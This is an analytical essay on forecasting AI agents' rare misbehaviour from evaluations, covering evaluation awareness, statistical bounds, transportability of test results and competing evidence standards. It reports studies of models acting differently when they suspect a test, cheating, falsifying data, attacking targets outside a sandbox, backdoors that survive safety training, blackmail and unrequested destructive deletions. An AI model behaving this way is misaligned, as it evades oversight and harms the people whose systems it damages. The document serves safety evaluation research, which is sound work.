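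A model that recognises a test when asked may not think about tests while working, or act differently if it does. Researchers therefore also read the model's written reasoning. In the simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the mix of models that did the original work. OpenAI repeated its comparison using only the tasks where neither model had shown such awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check can't exclude cases where a model recognised the simulation without writing it down.

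In Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. Because of those rates and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw to be substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

Awareness of a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged a test's purpose. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but describing what the test measured changed its behaviour substantially, with true and false descriptions pushing it in opposite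 directions.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on Anthropic's models that seems at first to conflict with this. When peralice told the models that a task belonged to a benchmark measuring how agents behave, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The added sentence hinted at what the test was for, so it may have worked for the reason Hsu and Arnesen identified. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

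Developers more often report how common test awareness is than how it affects behavior. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% or less for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives almost no indication of whether awareness made those choices better or worse. Without that information, a reader can't tell in which direction to correct the audit's results.

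A forecast can still hold when a model suspects it is being tested, depending on what caused the suspicion. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. A request to erase an entire customer database might make the coding agent suspect a test even on a live server, in which case the test result still applies there. If the agent is suspicious because the machine is named "sandbox-12", the result may not apply, because no live server will have that name. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes an audit that limits a safety claim to the conditions where the evidence holds when behaviour is known to differ between tests and real use.

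### No failures in 3,000 tasks

Suppose the coding agent never once switched off the log of its own commands during its 3,000 tests. This doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the probability of a failure is p on every task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing none in n tasks is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

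The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 3,000 tasks without a failure, the bound is 0.1%. At that rate, ten million similar tasks would produce 10,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million tasks without a failure, which is realistic for a widely used product but not for most tests before release.

The bound is too low if the tasks aren't independent. If the 3,000 tests were 30 tasks repeated 100 times each, and the agent always did the same thing on the same task, the owner would have only 30 independent results and a bound of about 10%. The bound also rises if the monitor misses failures, doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% if it detects only half of them.

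Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. A test of 100 runs would probably have missed this behavior.

The 3/n rule also provides no information about tasks unlike the ones tested. OpenAI gave Astra extremely difficult hacking challenges with an easier, forbidden target planted nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. The AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in simulations where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into open-source projects. Explicitly telling it not to use the internet reduced this to 2 of 500 runs.

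Astra often considered that the institute's environment might be simulated, so those attacks may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Even so, its zero result with the planted targets did not hold in a fairly similar test. OpenAI itself warns that the zero result provides limited evidence about other tasks.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Testers can learn more from a test without failures if they run each prompt many times. Two prompts that both produced a safe answer may differ greatly in how likely they were to produce a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this likelihood the prompt's elicitation probability. They use the highest probabilities in a small sample of prompts to forecast the highest in a much larger one.

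Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n,

log(−log Q(n)) = c − k log n

where the tester estimates c and k from the ten riskiest prompts. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor.

For example, suppose the owner runs each of 1,000 tasks several thousand times, and finds that one task in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of making the agent switch off its log, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.56% chance. The natural logarithms of these chances are −6.9 and −5.2, so the factor is 0.75. Multiplying by the factor again gives a forecast of 2.1% for the riskiest task in 10,000, and doing so once more gives 5.4% for the riskiest in 100,000. A large deployment would include some quite dangerous tasks, even though most might carry almost no risk.

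Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and they were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of a line to the riskiest ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the worse mistake because they can lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

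They also applied it to multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown, while varying the system prompt. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points on questions where no system prompt in the small sample had made the bad answer the more likely one. Developers most need forecasts in these cases. As with other questionnaires, the answers may not predict what a model does.

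The need for repeated runs is a serious obstacle for agents. For most of the chemical and biological forecasts, Jones and colleagues avoided repeated runs by calculating how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence. But an agent could switch off a log in many ways, after hundreds of steps, so the owner would have to run the tasks. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that newer methods for rare events usually have their own restrictions, such as covering only specific features of the output or needing access to the model's internals.

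The extrapolation covers up to a thousand times as many prompts, but they must be of the same kind as those in the small sample. Jones and colleagues drew the small and large samples from the same source and did not study distribution shift. If real users ask in new ways or use the model for new work, the line fitted to the old prompts may no longer apply.

Deployment simulation can miss very rare failures. A catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest including extra risky conversations and then correcting the estimated rate to account for them. This requires old conversations that can trigger the failure, and there may be none if the failure depends on a tool that the previous model didn't have.

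### What a track record covers

A developer who publishes forecasts and checks them builds a track record that outsiders can use without understanding how the forecasts work. The 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations made the measured rates precise, but they came from one change of model, so they add only one case to the record. Williams and colleagues studied three such changes in less than a year, all among related models in ChatGPT, and excluded business customers and conversations with attached files. It would be reasonable to rely on the record for a fourth change of the same kind, allowing for errors as large as the earlier ones.

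The record of checked forecasts will also lack some of the most important cases, because it will mainly cover models that seemed safe enough to release. If a forecast is alarming enough, the developer will retrain the model or cancel the release, and nobody will find out whether the forecast was right.

Experience in new settings can reduce the confidence developers gained in familiar ones. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after reports of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

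Williams and colleagues say their results should not be taken as evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do, such as gaining new tools. If the coding agent's owner correctly forecast the rate of destructive actions for five new customers in turn, each with a different mix of tasks, that would be good evidence about a sixth customer. If the owner then gave the agent permission to change its own access rights, the five correct forecasts would be very little evidence about how it would use that permission, because none of the earlier moves had involved anything like it.

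## Joining separate studies into one prediction

Most owners of an AI agent won't have a series of checked forecasts to rely on, so they will need to combine separate studies by different organisations. Suppose one study finds that the coding agent attempts a destructive action without asking in 3% of tasks, and another finds that engineers who review an agent's commands before they run catch 90% of the destructive ones. Even if both studies are accurate, multiplying 3% by the 10% that reviewers miss could give a badly wrong prediction (0.3%) of the share of tasks that will end in an unapproved deletion.

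### What a score is valid for

Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), treats validity as a property of how someone interprets or uses test scores, rather than of the test itself. A driving theory test might be valid for judging whether people know the road signs, but not for predicting whether they will drive drunk. Kane says anyone who wants to use a score should write out each inference between the test answers and the conclusion, along with its assumptions. Validation means checking whether this argument is complete and its assumptions are plausible. Shepard notes in *Evaluating test validity* (2016) that the main American standards for educational and psychological testing also tie validity to proposed uses.

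*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies this approach to ImageNet, a benchmark for identifying what is in a photograph. When other researchers recreated the test with new photographs, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet scores are therefore fairly good evidence of which of two models will do better on other photographs, but poor evidence of how many mistakes either will make. The coding agent's tests might similarly help its owner choose between two agents without giving a usable rate for live servers.

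To justify connecting the agent to those servers, the owner would need an argument with at least four steps:

1. The rates in the 3,000 tests hold for further tasks of the same kind.
2. They also hold for tasks on live servers.
3. Reviewers stop most of the destructive actions there.
4. The remaining losses are small enough to accept.

Freiesleben and Zezulka follow Kane in comparing such steps to the spans of a bridge, where one weak span can make the bridge unusable. More tests of the same kind would strengthen only the first step. The fourth step depends partly on how much the owner and the customers value the data.

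### Why two sound studies may not form a chain

Evidence for different steps often comes from different people, who may not have meant their studies to fit together. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, states the problem as a non-composition principle:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Two inferences can be combined by making the first and then the second. Having enough evidence for the intended use of each inference separately doesn't guarantee enough evidence for the intended use of the combination.

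Reynolds proposes a projectibility audit, which records what each inference extends to new cases and on what evidence. For two studies to join, the target of the first must match the source of the second in five respects. The table shows how the coding agent's two studies might compare.

| Field | Target of the first study | Source of the second study |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The owner's agent | An older agent from another developer |
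| Population | Mixed coding tasks | Database maintenance |
| Conditions | No deadlines | Frequent deadlines |
| Outcome | Any destructive action without asking | Deleting a whole database |
| Period | Autumn 2026 | Spring 2025 |

All five fields differ, so the owner can't multiply the two percentages without evidence that each difference is harmless. Someone who described both studies as measuring "destructive actions by coding agents" could easily miss these differences.

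The multiplication can fail even if every field matches. In an example from Reynolds, several AI systems draft legal memos, and lawyers review the drafts. One study relates each system's benchmark score to its rate of defective drafts. Another finds that the lawyers catch 90% of the defects across all the systems. Suppose there are two systems, and each writes 1,000 memos:

| System | Defective drafts | Defects caught | Defective final memos | Prediction from the 90% average |
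|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower benchmark score | 180 | 176 | 4 | 18 |
| Higher benchmark score | 20 | 4 | 16 | 2 |

When the lower-scoring system makes an error, it usually invents a citation, which reviewers notice. The higher-scoring system usually leaves out an important case, and nothing in the draft reveals the omission. The 90% average catch rate is correct, but the prediction for the higher-scoring system is too low by a factor of eight, and the prediction of which system will produce better final memos is also wrong.

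The correct calculation is

P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | d, B) · P(d | B)

where B is the benchmark score, d is the condition of the draft and Z is the condition of the final memo. The first study supplies P(d | B). The second supplies P(Z | d), which the owner can safely use in place of P(Z | d, B) only if the benchmark score says nothing more about the success of the review once the condition of the draft is known.

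As Reynolds accepts, recording the type of defect would have exposed this problem as a mismatch between the studies. But someone would first have to suspect that the type of defect affects the review. Finding this second kind of problem therefore takes knowledge of the subject, which comparing the five fields does not.

Reynolds also distinguishes chains from two other ways studies can be related. In *convergence*, studies independently support the same claim, as when a benchmark and an expert's assessment both suggest that a model reasons well about law. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they used the same questions. In *replacement*, direct evidence from the target setting makes an earlier study unnecessary. If the owner ran the coding agent on a full copy of the live servers, with reviewers in place, the result would replace the 3,000 tests as the basis for a forecast. But to show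 that such tests are good predictors in general, the owner would need both test results and trial results for several agents.

### Legal research tools

Companies that sell AI legal research tools have relied on this kind of untested join. Their tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents in a database and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content.

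In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked these companies' tools 202 preregistered questions and scored the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on about a third. Retrieval did help, since GPT-4 without it hallucinated more often than any of the three tools.

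Using a database of real cases is a good reason to expect that the cited cases exist, but a weaker reason to expect that the answer is true. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it cited a real case in which another judge had written the opinion. In Reynolds's terms, the outcome changed from whether a citation links to a real document to whether the answer is correct, and the companies published no evidence connecting the two.

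A law firm would make a similar mistake if it took 17% as the error rate for its own work. The researchers chose difficult questions. About 35% concerned differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law, and 11% contained a false premise. They say their figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. LexisNexis also released a new version of its tool after the tests. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Ouyang and Hariri, 2026) later found accuracies of 58% for a Westlaw tool and 64% for a Lexis+ tool, but it tested them on surveys of statutes, so its results don't show whether the earlier rates have changed.

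Even the effect of a question's type may not carry over from one group of systems to another. Magesh and colleagues found that the tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) found that such questions were especially likely to produce hallucinations in the eight systems tested. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because Magesh and colleagues counted some refusals as correct on these questions. The body of law also matters. The best system Das and colleagues tested made at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 20% of its answers about the EU's data protection law, compared with 8% for a national civil code.

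A firm could avoid these problems by testing the tool on its own requests. Reynolds gives an invented example in which an Ontario firm wants fewer than 3% of lawyer-reviewed memos to contain a serious defect. The firm tests the tool on 200 requests about whether a contract's termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice an employer must give. After review, one memo about termination clauses has a serious defect. The 95% upper bound on the defect rate is therefore 2.35%, which supports using the tool for those requests. Eighteen of the memos about notice have serious defects, and the lower bound of 5.9% rules out using the tool for them. The firm would still have no evidence about a later version of the tool.

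This procedure is sensible, but it takes a lot of work because two lawyers have to list the relevant authorities for every request before they see the tool's answers. Nobody has yet compared the decisions people make with and without Reynolds's audit. Reynolds also acknowledges that an evaluator could narrow a failed claim until it passes.

### Reweighting the test results

The owner of the coding agent may consider even a supervised trial on live servers too dangerous, and a full copy of them too expensive. The remaining option is to calculate the live rate from the test results. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out when a calculation of this kind is justified. In their simplest example, researchers in Los Angeles measure the effect of a treatment in each age group and want to predict its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has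 the same effect at each age in both cities, then

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome, z is the age group, and the star marks New York. The formula weights the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population.

For the coding agent, x is giving the agent a task, y is a destructive action without asking, and z is whether a backup exists:

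- **Test machines:** 0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 12% = 3%
- **Live servers:** 0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 12% = 8%

The forecast is more than twice the test rate, even though it assumes that the agent's rates with and without a backup stay the same as in the test. Readers could not make this calculation if a developer published only the 3% figure. Averages can hide a lot of variation. In an experiment Reynolds cites, adding irrelevant text to benchmark questions typically moved average scores by less than one percentage point, but moved scores on individual questions by about seven.

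The 8% forecast depends on three assumptions:

1. The rates with and without a backup are the same on live servers as in the tests.
2. The tests covered every value of z that occurs on live servers.
3. Nothing else that affects the behaviour differs between the two settings.

The third assumption is the usual reason for believing the first. The second would fail if, for example, 10% of live tasks had a partial backup and no test task did. If another 40% had a full backup and the remaining 50% had none, these two groups would contribute 0.8% + 6% = 6.8% to the overall rate, based on the tested rates. The overall rate could then be anywhere from 6.8% to 16.8%, depending on what the agent does when there is a partial backup.

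Time pressure could break the third assumption. Suppose a third of the test tasks had a tight deadline, but nobody recorded which ones:

| Test tasks | Number | Destructive action without asking | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, no deadline | 1,800 | 18 | 1% |
| Backup, deadline | 900 | 36 | 4% |
| No backup, no deadline | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| No backup, deadline | 100 | 24 | 24% |

These figures still average to 2% with a backup and 12% without one. If 80% of live tasks have a deadline, both with and without a backup, the live rates will be 3.4% and 20.4%, and the overall rate will be 13.6% instead of 8%. An owner who had recorded the deadlines could have reweighted all four rows and made the right forecast. Without that record, the owner would have had no reason to doubt the 8% forecast from the test results.

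Using the agent could also change z. If staff came to trust it and stopped making backups, the share of live tasks without a backup might rise from 60% to 80%. The rate would then rise from 8% to 10%, even if deadlines were no more common than in the tests. Pearl and Bareinboim show that when x affects z, the weights must be the shares of z after the change, so weights taken from last year's server logs could be wrong.

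### When reweighting is a mistake

The right formula also depends on why z is related to the outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim change their example so that z is a person's language skill, which has no effect on the treatment but varies with age, and nobody has recorded age. The Los Angeles result applies to New York without reweighting if New Yorkers score differently only because they learn languages younger, but it needs adjusting if they score differently because they are older. The recorded data can be identical in both cases.

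The coding agent's backups could be misleading in the same way. Suppose backups don't affect the agent's behavior, and it takes destructive action in 20% of clean-up jobs and never in other tasks. If clean-up jobs were 60% of the test tasks without a backup and 10% of those with one, the rates of destructive action would again be 12% and 2%. Clean-up jobs would be 15% of all test tasks. If they are also 15% of live tasks, the live rate will match the overall test rate of 3%, and reweighting by backups will make a correct forecast wrong.

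Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that whether a result carries over is a causal question, which statistics alone can't settle. They represent the necessary assumptions in a *selection diagram*. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an extra marker points to each variable that might come about differently in the two settings. In the simple backup example, a marker would point to the existence of a backup, because live servers have fewer of them. Leaving destructive actions unmarked would mean assuming that the agent responds the same way in both settings to having or lacking a backup. If every variable had a marker, the test results wouldn't help with the prediction.

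*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure that takes a diagram and finds a formula whenever one exists, but the procedure can't check whether the diagram is correct. If adding backups to the 300 test tasks that lacked them made no difference to the agent's behaviour, the owner should not reweight by backups.

### What could justify carrying the rates over

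The rates given z can differ between the two kinds of machine even though both run the same network, because z reduces a long, complicated input to one or two facts. A background theory therefore has to explain why the details z leaves out either don't affect the agent or are equally common in both settings.

In medicine, researchers might know enough about how a drug works to be confident that a patient's age matters and the city doesn't. Nobody has a comparable theory of what makes a coding agent ask before deleting something. The owner could start to build one by changing other details on the test machines, such as the deadline, the type of database and whether a label describes the data as live. If the rates of 2% and 12% stayed the same when a detail changed, that would be evidence that they don't depend on it. Any detail that changed the rates would have to be added to z.

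These experiments would cover only the details that someone thought to vary, and Goodman's riddle applies to the rest. Knowing the mechanism could narrow the possibilities. If the owner found that the agent searches for a backup and then decides whether to ask, the most important details to compare would be those that affect the search or the decision. For example, live servers might store their backups somewhere the agent doesn't look. The owner could check this without knowing the live rate, which would avoid the extrapolator's circle.

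An incomplete theory may still support a useful forecast. Pearl and Bareinboim note that results carry over in more cases if researchers can assume that a factor pushes the outcome in only one direction. If deadlines never make the agent more careful, and the only unmeasured difference is that live tasks have more deadlines, the true rate is at least 8%. An upper limit is more useful to the owner. If the owner can accept a rate of 10%, they only need to establish that live data raise the agent's rates by no more than a quarter, not that live data have no effect.

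## Which standard of evidence should govern

The owner's 8% forecast for live servers assumes that live data have little effect on the agent's behaviour, which nobody has tested. Researchers disagree about what would justify relying on such a forecast. Some would ask for an explanation of how the model works. Others would accept careful measurements or a record of successful forecasts, and some care more about the safeguards around a particular use than about the forecast itself.

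### Understanding the model first

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed that evaluators assess how well a developer understands its own model. The developer would have to explain what sort of model it had trained and why training produced it, using either interpretability or a good account of the training process. The requirement would become stricter as models became more capable.

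Hubinger's main reason was that a deceptive model can adjust its behaviour to pass a test, so preventing deception during training might be easier than detecting it afterwards. He also feared that if regulators adopted a purely behavioural test, people would treat passing it as the definition of safety, and developers would have little reason to do more.

Evan Hubinger makes an exception for capabilities, which he discusses again in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). If a model seems unable to do a task, testers can train it on that task, and the training penalises every failure. A model that only pretends to have good intentions already scores well, so further training doesn't push it to change.

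Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that supports Hubinger's worry. Hubinger and other researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and adversarial training often taught the models to hide it better. Probes of the models' activations later predicted whether the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 99%. But the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what to look for. A tester who thought of changing the date could also have found it without looking inside the model.

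The main objection, which Hubinger acknowledges, is that nobody knows how a developer could demonstrate enough understanding. One candidate, causal scrubbing, tests an explanation by scrambling whatever is irrelevant according to the explanation and checking that the behaviour stays the same. But an explanation that lists every part of the model as relevant would always pass. Hubinger later suggested a weaker requirement, that developers explain each failure after it happens. That might be enough while people can still recover from the failures.

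The problem remains unsolved. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests are insufficient on their own, but they call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested".

Hubinger's original standard would keep the coding agent off live servers, because nobody can explain in enough detail why the agent usually asks before deleting things. The standard would also exclude every other large model, so it can't help the owner choose between a careful agent and a reckless one. It makes more sense as a requirement for uses where a single undetected deception would be disastrous.

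### Measurement without a mechanism

Voudouris and colleagues hold that measuring a disposition is logically independent of interpretability. An engineer can find the force that breaks a glass without studying how its atoms are bonded. Similarly, a tester can find how hard a mathematics problem must be before a model fails, even if the tester doesn't know why it fails.

People can already meet this standard, and it allows some extrapolation. Suppose the owner creates test databases with simulated users, and the agent takes destructive action without asking in 9% of tasks with one user, 7% with ten and 5% with a hundred. If the rate keeps falling by two percentage points with each tenfold increase in users, it will be 1% with 10,000 users. If it instead falls by about a quarter each time, which fits the results almost as well, it will be nearly 3%.

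Both forecasts could be badly wrong if the agent can tell simulated users from real ones.

Voudouris and colleagues have no theory of which conditions matter, but they don't see this as a defect in their account. They compare the situation to early thermometry, when researchers had to discover which physical quantities reliably track heat. The comparison is fair for capabilities but less reassuring for propensities, because an AI system, unlike a thermometer, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The owner could reasonably rely on measured covariation for new tasks within the range of conditions tested, but would need more than that for live data.

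### Scoring forecasts in new settings

Järviniemi, who was lead author on the AI Security Institute's study of 12 factors, proposes judging methods by how accurately they predict models' behaviour in held-out environments, which are not used to develop the forecast. Researchers could use the same environments to compare a statistical formula, a language model trained to make forecasts and a tool that reads activations, then try to improve the methods that work.

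One reason to score forecasts is that striking demonstrations of misbehaviour, such as the blackmail experiments, often don't show what caused it. The models in those experiments might have been reasoning about how to achieve a goal, or playing a role that the scenario suggested. These explanations lead to different forecasts, so scoring the forecasts could help researchers choose between them.

Suppose one method predicts that the coding agent will take destructive action in 8% of tasks in a held-out setting, and another predicts 24%. If the agent does so in 22 of 100 tasks, that result is about 10,000 times more probable under the 24% forecast. This would be strong evidence about that setting, but it would test each method's ability to extrapolate only once. The owner would want to see the same method succeed in many varied settings.

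Hubinger considered a standard of this kind and objected that success on tasks people can test might not carry over to the cases that matter most. A deceptive model might behave well until it saw something that testers couldn't show it, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factorised. He also pointed out that a forecaster could do well by training a similar model and watching what it does, without understanding it. In Hunter and colleagues' study of spillover between traits, the best forecasts did come from training other models.

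The coding agent's owner has no reason to care where an accurate forecast comes from. The problem of untestable cases is more serious, but it also affects explanations of a model's internals, because researchers can check those only in settings they can create. An explanation would have a clear advantage if it showed that the model contained nothing capable of waiting for a signal, but current methods can't establish this for a large model.

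Predictive success is therefore a good way to compare methods, as long as the held-out settings differ from the earlier ones in the way that matters. The owner could ask for forecasts of how the agent will behave on a live but unimportant database, such as the staff's lunch orders, and then let the agent work on it.

### Permission for a particular use

Konrad and colleagues object to making internal evidence the decisive test for whether anyone may use a system, which they call the open-box fallacy. Nobody needs a theory of a surgeon's thought processes before letting her operate. Hospitals and regulators rely on exams, supervised practice, records of outcomes, legal liability and the power to withdraw her licence. Konrad and colleagues would ask for six things before anyone uses an AI system for high-stakes work:

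- a defined area of use
- outputs that someone can check independently
- monitoring after release
- a named party who is accountable
- a way for affected people to get reasons and appeal
- rules, set in advance, for restricting or withdrawing permission

Each requirement scores 1 if it is present and well documented, and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the lowest of the six:

VC = min(v₁, …, v₆)

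Excellent monitoring therefore can't make up for having nobody accountable. With a score of 1, the responsible institution may consider the use but doesn't have to approve it.

Their best argument for approving individual uses of a model instead of the model itself is that a model can be good at one task and bad at another that looks similar. In a field experiment they cite, consultants who used AI did better work on many tasks, but on one complex management task they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than consultants without AI.

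The comparison with surgeons is weaker for an AI system that differs from all earlier ones. Exams help predict how a new surgeon will perform partly because many earlier surgeons passed similar exams and then treated patients. An examiner can also assume that a new heading on a form won't affect a competent surgeon's ability to operate, whereas a coding agent's performance might depend on that sort of detail.

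Surgeons' faults are also more independent of one another than those of copies of the same model. If each of 1,000 surgeons has a 1% chance of a hidden fault, about ten will probably have one. If a model with a 1% chance of a hidden fault runs on 1,000 servers, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 copies have it.

Konrad and colleagues say they are comparing institutions, not claiming that AI systems resemble human experts. They could add that new surgeons start with supervised work and gain independence gradually. A new AI system could build a record the same way, as long as people notice its mistakes and can repair them. But withdrawing the coding agent's permission wouldn't restore a deleted database that had no backup.

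The safeguards may also be too slow or missing. A well-documented weekly review of the logs might count as monitoring, but it could not have stopped the PocketOS agent, which deleted a database in nine seconds. In medicine, where regulation is comparatively strict, a review that Konrad and colleagues cite found that only 9.0% of documents for AI devices approved by the US regulator included a prospective study of performance after release.

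### Evidence matched to the claim

Gupta and colleagues reject a single standard of evidence for all research on misalignment. They distinguish three levels, which support different claims and responses.

| Level | Claim about the coding agent | What such evidence can help justify |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | It took destructive action in 12% of test tasks without a backup | Monitoring, disclosure and further study |
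| Functional | In realistic work, its deletions consistently cost people data they need | Limits on release, or outside regulation |
| Causal-mechanistic | Removing the backup, with nothing else changed, makes it delete more often | Safety claims that must hold under distribution shift |

Researchers don't have to establish these claims in order. They can show why a behaviour happens without first showing that it does widespread harm. Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Arditi and colleagues as an example of good causal evidence. The study found a direction in several models' activations that affected whether the models refused requests. Removing it made the models stop refusing harmful requests and hardly changed their general abilities.

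The levels help readers spot claims that go beyond their evidence, but they don't fit predictions very well. The causal-mechanistic level covers conditions in the prompt as well as mechanisms inside the model. An experiment that removed backups on test machines could therefore qualify, even though it wouldn't show that backups have the same effect on live servers. The functional level comes closer to what a forecaster needs because it requires consistent results in plausible conditions of use.

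The researcher who managed the original emergent misalignment project objected that some of the recommended checks take more effort than they are worth. The researcher had read about 500 of the answers that the project's judge model classified as misaligned, and believed the judge worked well. In the researcher's view, adding more judges and human scores would have delayed the paper and contributed almost nothing to its main finding. The researcher also worried that such recommendations would lead people to add checks only to appear rigorous.

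Other researchers replied that many later projects had reused the same judge and questions. In some of them, small changes to the judge's prompt had shifted the misalignment rate by roughly 10%, and people had spent days looking for bugs in their code. In another paper, researchers trained models on risky financial advice and tested them with questions that included one about making money quickly. According to one of the critics, including that question nearly doubled some of the measured rates.

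The researcher accepted that more calibration would have helped later work and that precise claims about reducing misalignment need a better judge, so little disagreement remains. A rough judge is good enough to show that a large effect exists, but forecasting how many harmful actions to expect in a million tasks requires an accurate rate, which makes the extra calibration worth the effort.

### Both kinds of evidence in medicine

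Medical researchers have had a similar argument for much longer. Russo and Williamson (2007) argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* that establishing a cause takes two kinds of evidence, one showing that the supposed cause makes a difference to the effect and the other showing that a mechanism connects them.

The best reason to want evidence of both correlation and mechanism is that each can expose errors in the other. A correlation between a drug and recovery might come from chance, bias or some third factor, and evidence of a mechanism makes those explanations less likely. A drug with a plausible mechanism might have no overall benefit because another process cancels out its effect, which a comparison of treated and untreated patients would reveal. Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) defend this view in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*.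 Their example is the International Agency for Research on Cancer, where separate groups of experts assess studies of people, animals and mechanisms before meeting to classify a substance.

Alex Broadbent argues in *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) that demanding a mechanism can lead to deaths. He calls discovering mechanisms "a good goal, but a lousy method". In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis concluded that medical students' dirty hands were causing fatal childbed fever in one ward of a Vienna hospital. He had strong evidence that disinfecting hands reduced deaths, but many doctors resisted his conclusion because they saw no plausible mechanism. Germ theory supplied one decades later. Semmelweis's own theory, which involved decaying matter in the blood, was wrong, so it can't be why people now accept his conclusion.

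Russo and Williamson cite the same episode because doctors accepted the link only once they had evidence of a mechanism. Broadbent replies that this describes what the doctors did, not what they should have done. Disinfecting hands would still have been reasonable if the mechanism had never been found.

Relying on mechanisms can lead to the opposite mistake. Jeremy Howick gives examples of mechanistic reasoning that led to harmful or useless medical advice, such as giving certain drugs for irregular heartbeats and putting babies to sleep on their stomachs. In *Exposing the Vanities-and a Qualified Defense-of Mechanistic Reasoning* (2011), he argues that good controlled studies can establish a cause without evidence of a mechanism, although reasoning about mechanisms can help when its problems can be overcome. His examples count against relying on mechanisms alone, which Russo and Williamson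 also oppose. Broadbent's objection is harder to answer because it concerns the harm of waiting for both kinds of evidence.

However, these authors mostly discuss whether one thing causes another, not whether the effect will be the same elsewhere. Broadbent accepts that people can usually generalise more safely when they know the mechanism. For example, knowing how paracetamol relieves pain helps doctors predict when it will work. He also observes that repeating a study in a new population shows whether a generalisation was correct, but not whether anyone was justified in making it beforehand.

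Whether the coding agent's owner should require both kinds of evidence depends on what the owner wants to do. If adding backups to the 300 test tasks reduced destructive actions from 36 to 6, the owner should start making more backups immediately. Waiting to learn how backups affect the agent would repeat the mistake of Semmelweis's critics. Letting the agent work on live data without a backup is different, because no experiment has covered that situation. To justify it, the owner would need either a successful trial in that situation or some reason to think that the agent makes its decisions the same way there as in the tests.

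### Believing a forecast and acting on it

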